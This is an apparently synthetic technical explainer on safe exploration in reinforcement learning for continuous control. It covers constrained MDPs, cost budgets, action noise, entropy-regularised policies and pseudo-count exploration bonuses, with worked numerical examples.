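# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning for continuous control

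## What does safe exploration mean in continuous control?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its later choices to score higher. Continuous control deals with machines whose states and commands vary smoothly, such as a robot arm with its joint angles and motor torques. To learn, the agent has to explore by trying actions that do not look best based on its experience so far, to find out what they lead to. Some of these actions can wreck the machine or injure a bystander. Safe exploration is the problem of gathering enough experience to learn from while keeping such harm within a limit.

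*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, cites a 2008 paper by Hans and colleagues, which defined an agent as safe if it never entered a state that people had labelled unsafe. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel instead defined an agent as safe if it could always return to where it had been, so that every mistake was reversible. This definition suits some robots, but Ray and colleagues object that it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

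In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration among five research problems for the safety of learning systems, and thought it was arguably the most studied. One of their examples was a robot helicopter that engineers can program to override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works as long as only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They argued that designers probably couldn't list every possible failure in advance for an agent that runs a power grid.

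### A robot on a square floor

In a small example, a point robot has to cross a square floor, one unit on a side, from the lower left corner to the upper right. A rectangular hazard between the two corners spans 0.5 to 0.9 horizontally and 0.3 to 0.8 vertically, covering 20% of the floor. The robot can drive into the hazard, but every moment inside does damage. This is a simplified version of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for testing whether agents keep to safety constraints while they train. Its simplest robot, Point, turns and drives on a plane, and its hazards are circles on the ground that offer no resistance. The successor suite, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), keeps both the robot and the hazards.

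The state s is the robot's position (x, y), where each coordinate can take any value from 0 to 1. The action a is a move of at most 0.05 along each axis. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state; it may give one action or a probability distribution over actions. After each step the environment returns a reward e, which in this task is 1 if the robot is at the goal and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run of 1,000 steps, after which the robot starts again from its corner.

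The agent aims for a high return, the sum of the rewards it collects. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) uses the plain sum for tasks that end and a discounted sum for tasks that go on forever. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

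A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for moving from one state to the next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The point robot satisfies this because it comes to a complete stop after each move. A heavier robot would not, because two such robots at the same position but with different speeds end up in different places even if they take the same action. Adding velocity to the state fixes this, but the state then has four numbers instead of two. The states of real machines gain dimensions very quickly in this way.

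### Where the robot spends its time

Once a policy is fixed, so is the share of time that the robot spends in each part of the floor, apart from chance. The occupancy measure records this. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, write it as the average, over the steps of an episode, of the probability density of being in state s at each step:

ρ(s) = (1/T) · [ρ₁(s) + ρ₂(s) + … + ρ_T(s)]

Here T is the length of the episode. A policy that wanders evenly over the whole floor spends 20% of its steps in the hazard, while one that drives straight to the goal and stays there spends about six steps out of 1,000 in it, or 0.6%.

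An agent that starts with no knowledge of the goal faces a long run of zeros, because the task reward is silent until the robot happens to reach the corner. Designers therefore add a second reward that the agent computes for itself, the exploration bonus i, which is high in unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar. The agent then learns from the total

r = e + βi

where the weight β sets how much novelty is worth in units of task reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give the same sum without the weight, and mention 1/√n as a bonus that earlier work had used, with n the number of visits to a state. If one divides the floor into 100 equal cells, the first visit to a cell earns a bonus of 1, the hundredth earns 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. With β = 0.5, entering a fresh cell pays half as much as a step at the goal. The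 cells are a convenience of the example: exact positions on a continuous floor practically never recur, so a literal count would stay at one everywhere.

The methods that matter most here are model-free. A model is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a model-free agent does not learn one. It may still learn other functions, such as a value function that estimates how much reward will follow from a state, a density estimator that records where the agent has been, or a safety critic that predicts future cost or the probability of failure. Some exploration bonuses are also model-free. Burda and colleagues, for example, reward the error a network makes in predicting the output of a second, fixed random network on the current observation. Older bonuses that reward the error in predicting the next observation need a learned model.

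A model-based agent can predict where an action leads before taking it, which gives it a safety advantage over a model-free agent. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a finite set of models that fit the data so far and require the planned behaviour to satisfy the constraints under all of them. They report safe exploration in simulation and on robot hardware.

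### Cost and the budget

Damage needs to be measured separately from reward. Let the cost c be 1 for each step the robot spends in the hazard and 0 otherwise. We could subtract a penalty from the reward for each hazard step, but a designer would have to know the layout to tell how large the penalty must be. For the point robot, the straight route takes 20 steps, about six of them in the hazard. The shortest route that avoids the hazard passes above it and takes 26 steps, so the robot loses six steps of reward at the goal. Each extra step of detour saves one step in the hazard. Without discounting, a penalty of 0.9 per hazard step therefore makes the straight route best, and a penalty of 1.1 makes the full detour best. The threshold between them would change if the hazard moved.

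Ray and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can translate a desired level of safety into the right penalty before running the learning algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not control how the agent behaves during training.

Their alternative is to keep reward and cost apart, in a constrained Markov decision process, a formalism they take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The problem becomes

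maximise J(π) subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where J is the objective, E stands for the average over chance, and d is the cost budget for an episode. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which d is infinite. J is usually the return on the task. It can also be a measure of how evenly the agent covers the state space, as in the constrained entropy maximisation of Yang and Spaan.

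If the cost is 1 inside the hazard and 0 outside, the expected cost of an episode is T times the occupancy of the hazard, so the budget limits that occupancy. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which on the square floor would let the robot spend 2.5% of its time in the hazard on average. A robot that wandered evenly over the floor would have an expected cost of 200, eight times the budget.

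Many algorithms discount costs just as they discount rewards. Yang and Spaan argue that costs counted against a budget should not be discounted. An electric vehicle's battery holds a limited charge, and a unit drawn late in the trip drains it as much as a unit drawn early. With γ = 0.99, a step spent in the hazard halfway through the episode would count for less than a hundredth of one at the start.

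Someone still has to write the cost function, so critics argue that this approach only moves the difficulty from one hand-written signal to another. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. The conjecture is plausible, but it does not address hazards that nobody anticipated.

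### Three demands under one name

In papers on reinforcement learning, "safe" may mean very different things: that the final policy satisfies a constraint on average, that the agent satisfies it at every step, or that the agent satisfies it throughout learning.

A limit on average cost is the weakest requirement. The straight route through the hazard has a cost of about six per episode, well under the limit of 25, so the best policy for the constrained problem drives through the hazard every time. Such a limit also allows rare disasters. A robot that avoids the hazard for 39 episodes and spends all of the fortieth in it has a mean cost of exactly 25, which still meets the limit.

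In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven safety constraint formulations and divide most of them into those that hold on average and those that hold with probability 1. In the strict version, the cost must not exceed a threshold at any step, with probability 1. For a point robot that incurs a cost whenever it is in a hazard, a threshold of zero means never entering the hazard. They note that strict constraints usually increase safety but reduce reward.

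A limit on the probability that an episode contains any entry into the hazard falls between the two. That probability cannot exceed the expected number of steps inside, so a budget of d = 0.01 guarantees that the robot enters the hazard in at most one episode in a hundred, while a budget of 25 gives no such guarantee. Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a limit on the total that must hold in every episode into an every-step rule. The agent tracks its remaining budget, and no step may use more than what is left. With a budget of 25, a robot that had spent 25 steps in the hazard would have to stay out until the episode ended.

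To satisfy a constraint at every step, a machine with momentum must avoid both the forbidden area and any state from which it cannot help entering that area. Suppose a robot travels at 0.2 units per second and can brake at 0.2 units per second squared, so it needs 0.1 units to stop. If it is 0.05 units from the edge of the forbidden area and heading towards it, it has not yet broken the constraint but can no longer avoid doing so, unless it can swerve. The safe set contains only the states from which the agent can avoid violations indefinitely, and it is usually smaller than the set of states that currently satisfy the constraint.

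During learning, an agent produces a long series of policies and has to run each of them to get its data. Safe exploration requires all of these policies to be safe, including the last. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, treat this requirement as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had defined the problem in much the same way in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Yet many benchmark studies, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), compare algorithms only on the return and cost of the final policy.

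Choosing a safety constraint is separate from choosing when it must hold. An agent can enter a hazard thousands of times in training before it learns a policy that never does. It can also stay within an average budget throughout training and still cause a lot of damage. Ray and colleagues trained their Point robots for 10 million steps with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, a rate that would allow 250,000 unsafe steps over the run. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, observe that most existing guarantees hold either only after learning has converged or only in expectation. Neither kind is enough for their example of a Mars rover, because a single violation can cause damage.

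The importance of the last demand depends on where the agent learns. An agent that trains in an accurate simulator, or from a large store of recorded data, can fail any number of times. Yang and colleagues point out that perfect simulators are rare in robotics and autonomous driving, and that the problem returns as soon as a policy trained in simulation continues to learn on the real machine.

### Why the bonus leads towards the hazard

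Any agent that learns by trial and error is hard to keep safe during learning, and an exploration bonus makes this harder. Suppose the robot has visited only the lower left quarter of the floor, 25 of the 100 cells, all of them harmless. Each of the other 75 cells still offers the full bonus, and 20 of them are hazardous. Hazardous cells therefore make up 27% of the unvisited cells, compared with 20% of the whole floor. If the robot then visits every harmless cell and avoids the hazard, only hazardous cells remain unvisited, and they keep their full bonus because the bonus falls only with visits.

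The agent learns about danger from the same visits. A safety critic trained on those first 25 cells has only zero costs in its data, so it has no basis for predicting anything else further out. The cost also jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge, so the agent gets no warning as it approaches. Ray and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation of standard model-free methods that don't store past experience, because these methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

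Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that common exploration strategies either choose actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, without trying to avoid danger. They suspected that more purposeful exploration could do more harm than random moves. With the point robot, for example, random moves near the edge carry it in and out of the hazard, whereas a policy trained on the bonus heads for the middle. But they thought a little prior knowledge would often be enough to tell which actions are dangerous, just as a person who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book instead of a tiger. Yang and colleagues took a stronger view of the need for prior knowledge, holding that safe exploration of a completely unknown environment is almost impossible.

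## Why is random variation in the actions not enough?

Most algorithms for continuous control explore by making the agent's actions partly random, without an exploration bonus. The agent then tries actions close to the ones it currently rates best. This takes almost no computation and no record of the states the agent has visited. However, varied actions do not necessarily take the agent to varied states.

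### Action noise

In the usual set-up, a neural network outputs a mean μ(s) and a spread σ(s) for each part of the action, and the agent takes

a_t = μ(s_t) + σ(s_t) · ε_t

where ε_t is a random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Other algorithms learn only the mean and add noise of a size that the designer chooses. By default each ε_t is independent of the ones before it, which makes it white noise.

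White noise largely cancels itself out. Suppose a robot on a long straight track moves 0.01 to the left or right at random at each step. After N steps, its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start is 0.01 · √N. That is about 0.32 after 1,000 steps, although the robot has travelled 10 units in all. If it instead keeps each random direction for 100 steps of the same size, it makes ten moves of length 1 and typically ends up √10, or about 3.2, from the start.

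An old way to get such persistence is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which makes each noise value resemble the previous one:

ε_{t+1} = φ · ε_t + √(1 − φ²) · w_t

Here w_t is white noise, and φ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous step's noise carries over. With φ = 0.85 and steps of the same typical size, the robot on the track would end up about 1.1 from its start after 1,000 steps.

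Coloured noise has power proportional to 1/f^κ at frequency f, where the colour κ is 0 for white noise, 1 for pink and 2 for red. A higher κ means more slow drift and less fast jitter, so successive values are more strongly correlated. To generate the noise, a program draws random Fourier coefficients, multiplies them by f^(−κ/2), converts them back into a sequence over time and rescales it to variance 1. Each value, taken alone, still has the same normal distribution as in white noise.

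*Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that pink noise beat both white and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise across a wide range of tasks, and recommended it as the default. But the best colour depends on the task and the algorithm. *Colored Noise in PPO* (Hollenstein, Martius and Piater, 2023) found that a colour of 0.5 worked best on average for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that learns only from data its current policy has just collected. In one maze, red noise was best for a point robot and white noise for a four-legged one.

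López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, drove a simulated robot arm with noise alone for 100 episodes of 50 steps. The gripper's greatest distance from its start averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. Red noise also cut the jerk in the commands 19-fold, which matters because jerky commands wear out motors.

Reaching further did not always help the robot learn. Over 6,000 training runs on four manipulation tasks, López and Cruz found that most coloured noises sped up learning on average, but most of the gain came from the easiest task, moving the gripper to a target. On a task that required grasping a block, 15 of the 48 coloured strategies learned significantly more slowly than white noise. They suggest that correlated noise may hold the gripper open or closed for too long to discover a grasp. No strategy had a significantly higher final success rate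 than white noise. They also warn that strongly correlated noise can drive a robot into the boundaries of its workspace. Such noise can keep the robot moving in one random direction even when that direction leads into a hazard.

### Policy entropy and soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, pays the agent for being random. Its objective is

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · ( r_t + α · H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

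where H(π(·|s)) = −E[log π(a|s)] is the policy entropy in state s, and the temperature α sets how much entropy is worth in units of reward. The policy that maximises this objective chooses actions with probability

π(a|s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

where Q(s, a) is the total of future reward and entropy that the agent expects after action a. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the agent is 2.7 times as likely to take it at α = 1, and 148 times as likely at α = 0.2. In practice the policy is a Gaussian whose samples pass through a function that keeps them within the allowed range. Many implementations also adjust α automatically to hold the entropy near a target.

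Before that last step, the entropy of a Gaussian is ½ · ln(2πeσ²) for each dimension of the action. The formula includes the spread σ but not the mean or the state, so an agent can collect the full entropy reward without visiting new states.

Suppose a motor drives a pendulum one metre long but can supply only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. To get the pendulum to the top, the motor has to push repeatedly in time with the swing. A policy that instead draws a new torque 20 times a second, uniformly from the motor's whole range, has the highest possible entropy, but its pushes mostly cancel. If friction reduces a free swing by about two thirds in ten seconds, the pendulum typically stays within about 7° of the bottom. It would need about 120 times its average energy to reach the top.

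Waiting longer does not help a policy that jitters at random. In a physics tutorial, McKinstrie, Stirling and Helmy (2021) show that a damped oscillator driven by noise settles into a steady random state, whereas the energy of an undamped one keeps growing. A policy that always pushes at full torque in the direction of motion is not random, but it swings the pendulum higher each time until it goes over the top. The jittering policy has high policy entropy but low state entropy, because it mostly visits a small part of the state space.

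### How well Gaussian policies cover a space

A Gaussian also has only one peak, so it cannot favour two separate actions over the ones between them. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle by steering −1 or +1. A Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 gives both options a fair chance, but steering straight ahead is 1.65 times as likely as either of them. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Dual-Flow Reinforcement Learning with State-Aware Exploration* that single-peaked policies sample too many poor actions between the good ones. Their policy, which can have several peaks, achieved more than twice soft actor-critic's return on a simulated humanoid running task, though this does not show how many states the agent visited.

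*PolicyFlow* (Yang, Liu and Chen, 2026) replaces the Gaussian in PPO with a continuous normalising flow, a network that gradually transforms random numbers into actions and can produce several separate clusters of them. Heat maps from a maze with four equally rewarded goals show that the Gaussian policy visited much of the maze only rarely. The flow policy covered more, and it reached nearly everywhere when an extra term spread out its actions. The paper gives no coverage figures for the maze, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

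In a second test, Yang and colleagues placed six goals in a circle and ran each trained policy 1,000 times from the centre. The Gaussian policy reached only some of the goals. Two earlier methods with equally flexible policies but no entropy term did no better, each settling on a few goals, so a flexible policy is not enough on its own. On eight standard robot tasks, the flow policy's final reward differed significantly from Gaussian PPO's on only three, so better coverage may matter less where the reward already guides the agent.

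Policy entropy can still help exploration. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a task in which soft actor-critic found its way round a wall while PPO got stuck behind it. But neither action noise nor policy entropy depends on where the agent has already been. An agent that has crossed the same corridor a thousand times gets as much entropy reward for crossing it again as for entering a new one.

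### What policy entropy does near a constraint

Policy entropy also affects how close the learned policy comes to danger. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) combined an entropy reward with penalties for entering failure states. The resulting policies kept away from constraints and favoured states from which many safe futures were possible.

An action is viable if the agent can still avoid failure indefinitely after taking it. In a state with n viable actions, a policy that takes only those has an entropy of at most ln n. One test uses a grid where the agent can move in four directions and a fence stops it from stepping off a cliff. Away from the cliff, the limit is ln 4, or 1.39. Beside the cliff, only three moves remain, so the limit falls to ln 3, or 1.10, and the most entropy reward the agent can earn per step falls by 0.29α, where α is the temperature.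 Because the objective adds up entropy over the whole future, states that tend to lead to the cliff also lose value, though less the further away they are. As the temperature rose from 1 to 8, the agent's most likely path moved away from the cliff and took longer to reach the target.

A model-free agent does not know in advance which actions are viable, so Massiani and colleagues penalized failure instead of restricting the agent to viable actions. No finite penalty makes the random policy completely safe, because the exponential rule gives every action some probability. For example, if an unsafe action brings a penalty of 10 but is otherwise as good as a safe one, at α = 1 the agent takes it about once for every 22,000 times it takes the safe action, and at α = 4 about once for every 12. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty pushes the probability of every unsafe action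 below any chosen level and makes the most likely action safe wherever safety is still possible. The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions with deterministic dynamics, so the evidence for continuous control is experimental.

Massiani and colleagues trained soft actor-critic policies at fixed temperatures, then tested them by taking only the most likely action and adding random disturbances to it. One task rewarded an upright pendulum for leaning towards 40°, further than its motor could hold it, and counted 90° as failure. With disturbances of up to half the motor's maximum torque, policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, compared with 96% at 0.2 and 100% at 0.4. The policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum more upright and so earned less reward.

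The results for a simulated one-legged hopper were noisier. With disturbances of up to half the maximum torque, the success rate rose from 31% at a temperature of 0.1 to 95% at 0.9, then fell to 83% at 1.0, with large differences between training runs. Some policies trained at the highest temperatures had learned to stand still, which is safe but does not complete the task.

The benefit depends on the penalty being large enough for the temperature. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which entropy leads the agent into a state it cannot recover from. The agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the range of actions earns a reward of 1 and the rest lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1. The best policy is clearly to enter the good state and act precisely. But the actions range from −1 to 1, an interval of length 2, of which the winning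 actions occupy 0.2. Leaving out discounting, the two states are worth about

good: 1 + α · ln 0.2  bad: −1 + α · ln 2

At α = 1 these come to −0.6 and −0.3, so soft actor-critic chooses the bad state, where it can act at random without losing anything more. It would choose the good state if α were below about 0.87, or if the bad state lost 2 instead of 1. Zhang and colleagues found that soft actor-critic failed similarly when controlling a simulated fast vehicle and quadrotor, where only a narrow range of actions could prevent failure, although PPO learned both tasks. Massiani and colleagues also found that a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty.

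Random actions near a hazard also cause safety violations. In *SafeTAC*, Kim, Heo and Oh (2022) argued that soft actor-critic can sample unnecessary actions that lead an agent into an irreversible situation. They replaced its entropy term with Tsallis entropy, a generalisation that lets the optimal policy exclude such actions. They kept some exploration because a policy optimised only for safety may freeze in one place.

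Suppose the point robot is 0.02 from the edge of its hazard and its moves towards or away from the edge have a spread of 0.02. If its mean action is to stay put, it enters the hazard on 16% of steps. If its mean action is to retreat by 0.02, it still enters on 2.3% of steps. Even a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one in an episode of 1,000 steps.

These figures do not contradict Massiani and colleagues, who tested policies after training, with the policies' randomness switched off. Their agents learned to keep their distance from penalties, which an agent receives during training only when it fails. Switching off the randomness is not a solution for an agent that is still learning, because it needs the randomness to explore.

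## How can visits be counted when no state occurs twice?

An exploration bonus of 1/√N needs a count N for each state, but in a continuous space almost every state is new. Methods for continuous control therefore use a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has visited a state or others like it. The designer has to decide how alike two states must be before a visit to one counts as a visit to the other.

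### Why the bonus is 1/√N

An agent that tries an action N times in the same state can average the rewards it received. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this average is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

of the true mean. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.136 after 100 tries and 0.0136 after 10,000. An agent that adds the margin to its average treats every action as about as good as the data allow, so it keeps returning to an action until the evidence against it is strong.

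In 2008 Strehl and Littman built this idea into MBIE-EB, an algorithm for finite numbers of states and actions. It gives each state the value

V(s) = max over a of [ R̂(s, a) + γ · Ê[V(s′)] + β/√N(s, a) ]

where R̂ is the average reward so far and Ê averages over next states s′ as often as they have followed. Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, restate its guarantee. With high probability, the agent's policy comes within ε of the best achievable value on all but roughly

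|S|² · |A| / ( ε³ · (1 − γ)⁶ )

steps, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. MBIE-EB is model-based, because the recorded frequencies predict the next state. The model-free methods below keep its bonus but lose its guarantee.

A bonus that shrinks much faster is not enough. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm with a bonus of at most β/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in this sense. After 10,000 tries, 1/N is 0.0001 but the margin of error is still 0.0136, so early bad luck could make the agent abandon a good action permanently.

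The theory also requires a very large weight β, above 100 for MBIE-EB with γ = 0.99, but Ali Taïga and colleagues note that experimenters had used values between 0.01 and 0.05. Practical bonuses therefore have the form the theory prescribes but are much smaller.

### Cells and hash codes

The simplest pseudo-count divides the state space into cells and counts visits to each cell. Each step takes one table lookup and one addition, and the only setting is the cell width. Wide cells make exploration faster but cruder. If the square floor has 25 cells instead of 100, the bound for MBIE-EB falls 16-fold, because it depends on the square of the number of states. But Ali Taïga and colleagues show that an agent that treats merged states as one may never learn the best policy. On the square floor, the hazard begins at x = 0.5, so a cell from 0.4 to 0.6 can contain both safe floor and hazard, and visits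 to the safe half also lower the bonus on the hazardous half.

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, replaced the grid with SimHash, a kind of locality-sensitive hashing. Such methods give each state a short code, and similar states are more likely to share one. The program first draws a k × D matrix A of normally distributed random numbers, where D is the number of inputs and k is the length of the code. The code of state s is then

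φ(s) = sgn( A · g(s) )

where g is an optional preprocessing step and sgn keeps only the signs. Each row of A defines a random plane through the origin, and the sign records which side of it the state is on. After each batch of experience, the program raises the count n of every code it has met and trains the policy on e + β/√n(φ(s)), where e is the task reward. Each state costs k · D multiplications and one table lookup, however long the agent has been running.

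A longer code separates states more finely. Two states whose directions from the origin differ by 18° agree on each sign with probability 0.9, so they share a 16-sign code 19% of the time and a 32-sign code 3% of the time.

SimHash compares directions, so it can give the same code to states that are far apart. If the origin is the robot's starting corner, (0.1, 0.1) near the start and (0.9, 0.9) near the goal lie in the same direction and always share a code. Sixteen random lines through that corner divide the floor into only about nine wedges. Adding a constant third coordinate to every position solves this problem, because the dividing lines no longer have to pass through the corner.

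Tang and colleagues tested SimHash on four simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, using trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO. The agent never earned a reward with Gaussian action noise alone, but it reached the goal in all four tasks when the SimHash bonus was added. Another bonus, based on a learned model of the dynamics, did better on a task with a running robot and worse on one in which a swimming robot gathers objects.

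Hashing raw images worked less well. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 0 with or without SimHash on raw pixels. It scored 75 with codes that a neural network learned from the images and 238 with hand-designed features, so what the code represents can matter more than its length. Tang and colleagues also point out that the agent receives the bonus for a new state only after reaching it, so it still needs undirected exploration at the start.

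### Kernel counts

Cells and codes both have sharp borders, so two positions very close together can fall on different sides of a border and share no visits. Schenke and Wallscheid (2021), in *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration*, also object that fine resolution needs a large table, and that a program usually cannot work back from a rare code to the state that produced it. They instead use a kernel, a smooth function that gives each past visit less weight the further it is from the state in question.

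Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, turn such a kernel into a count:

N̂(x) = Σⱼ exp( −‖x − xⱼ‖² / (2h²) )

The sum runs over all past visits xⱼ, and the bandwidth h sets how far each visit's influence extends. In their version, x includes both the state and the action, and each dimension has its own bandwidth. A visit raises the count by 1 at its own location and by at most 1 anywhere else.

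Suppose the agent has visited 0, 0.1 and 0.5 on a line and now considers 0.05.

| Bandwidth h | Share from 0 | Share from 0.1 | Share from 0.5 | Pseudo-count | Bonus 1/√N̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.667 | 2.66 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.00004 | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000037 | 0.0000037 | almost 0 | 0.0000075 | 366 |

At h = 0.5 all three visits count, even the one at the far end. At h = 0.1 only the two neighbours do. At h = 0.01 the point counts as almost unvisited. The formula then divides by the square root of a number close to zero, which makes the bonus hundreds of times larger than the reward for a step at the goal. Counting the current visit too prevents this, because the pseudo-count is then at least 1, and the three bonuses become 0.52, 0.60 and 1.00. Bellemare and colleagues instead add 0.01 to the count, which limits 1/√N to 10.

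Whitney and colleagues set the bandwidth with a statistical rule of thumb that narrows it as visits accumulate and widens it for data with more dimensions. For 10,000 visits in two dimensions, the rule gives about 0.06. The rule assumes independent, normally distributed data, which exploration does not produce, but the researchers found that changing the bandwidth by less than a factor of ten made little difference.

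The larger problem is speed, because every query compares the new point with all past visits. Whitney and colleagues found this too slow beyond roughly 100,000 entries, and their experiments ran for up to a million steps. They therefore merged near-duplicates and limited the table to 32,768 entries. Once the table is full, each new entry replaces a random old one, whose weight is spread evenly over the rest. The total count stays the same, so the bonus still falls towards zero. Even a very small table gave almost the same exploration rewards as an unlimited one.

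### Counts from a density model

Bellemare and colleagues derived a count from a density model, a program that learns how probable each state is from the states it has seen. It needs no measure of distance between states. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives to a state, and ρ′ the probability it gives to the same state after learning from one more visit. If the model kept true counts, with N visits to this state out of n in total, then

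ρ = N / n and ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

These are two equations with two unknowns. The first gives n = N/ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The formula relies on the fact that one more visit changes the model's estimate much less for a familiar state than for an unfamiliar one. For a state that makes up 3 of 100 visits, ρ is 0.03 and ρ′ is 4/101, or 0.0396, and the formula returns exactly 3. A model that generalises gives some probability to unseen states, so N need not be a whole number. For example, a state whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03 has a pseudo-count of 1.94.

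The derivation assumes that ρ and ρ′ are probabilities and so cannot exceed 1. Bellemare and colleagues worked with a countable set of states, and *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) uses a finite set. In a continuous space, the model returns a density instead, which exceeds 1 wherever visits are concentrated enough. If the density at the robot's position rises from 2 to 2.1 per unit of area, the formula gives 2 × (1 − 2.1) / 0.1 = −22 visits, and the bonus 1/√N is undefined. The result also depends on the units, because measuring the floor in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 10,000.

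One remedy is to go back to cells. A cell measuring 0.1 by 0.1 has an area of 0.01, so the two densities become probabilities of 0.020 and 0.021, and the formula gives 19.6 visits. The other remedy uses the prediction gain, which is the rise in the logarithm of the probability:

PG = ln ρ′ − ln ρ, N ≈ 1 / (e^PG − 1) = ρ / (ρ′ − ρ)

Bellemare and colleagues introduced this approximation, which becomes exact as ρ′ approaches zero. In the example it gives 20. It depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so the units cancel, and the count is positive whenever a visit raises the density. As the cells shrink, the cell method's count approaches this value. If the density model is a sum of kernels over many visits, the result is almost exactly the kernel count.

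The theory requires the density model to learn from each state once, in order, and to react less and less as data accumulate, but Ostrovski and colleagues found that a neural density model trained better at a constant learning rate. They therefore multiplied the prediction gain by 0.1/√n, where n is the number of training steps so far. They also set negative gains to zero, because an update sometimes lowered the probability of the state that the network had just seen. Each agent step required two evaluations of the network and one update, so they had to use a much smaller network than usual. Their inputs were Atari images reduced to 42 × 42 pixels with eight shades of grey, so the set of possible inputs was huge but finite. A network can also estimate counts without a density model, for example by learning to predict random coin flips.

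### When the estimate is wrong

Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts on the game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was close to zero the first time the chicken got there and then grew roughly in proportion to the real number of crossings. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, and their ratio between common and rare events was also wrong.

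Ali Taïga and colleagues proved that if a model's probabilities, and the amounts by which they rise after a visit, stay within constant factors of the true ones, the pseudo-count stays within constant factors of the true count. They also showed that too high a pseudo-count makes the bonus too small, so the agent explores too little and MBIE-EB's guarantee is less likely to hold. If the pseudo-count is too low, the agent explores too much, and a bonus √p times the correct size, with p above 1, raises the bound on the number of steps by a factor of p.

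In the earlier example of a state with 3 visits out of 100, if the model's probability estimate rises twice as much as it should after another visit, ρ′ is 0.0492 and the pseudo-count is 1.5. The bonus is 0.82 instead of 0.58, and the bound doubles. If the estimate rises half as much as it should, the pseudo-count is 6 and the bonus is 0.41. A designer who knows how far the pseudo-count can be from the true count can raise β until the agent never under-explores. If the pseudo-count is always between half and twice the true count, this multiplies the bound by at most four.

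Ali Taïga and colleagues describe over-exploration as mild because it only takes longer, whereas under-exploration can make exploration fail altogether. This is true if the extra time is the only drawback, but a robot that can damage itself may also visit more hazards when it explores for longer. The theorem covers only finite state spaces and an algorithm that plans with a learned model, so for model-free continuous control it suggests the direction of the error but not its size.

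### A reward that shrinks while the agent learns

Most learning algorithms assume that the same action in the same state always brings the same reward on average. Even with exact counts, a count-based bonus breaks this assumption, because each visit lowers the bonus. The best place to go therefore changes as the agent explores, and no fixed policy stays optimal.

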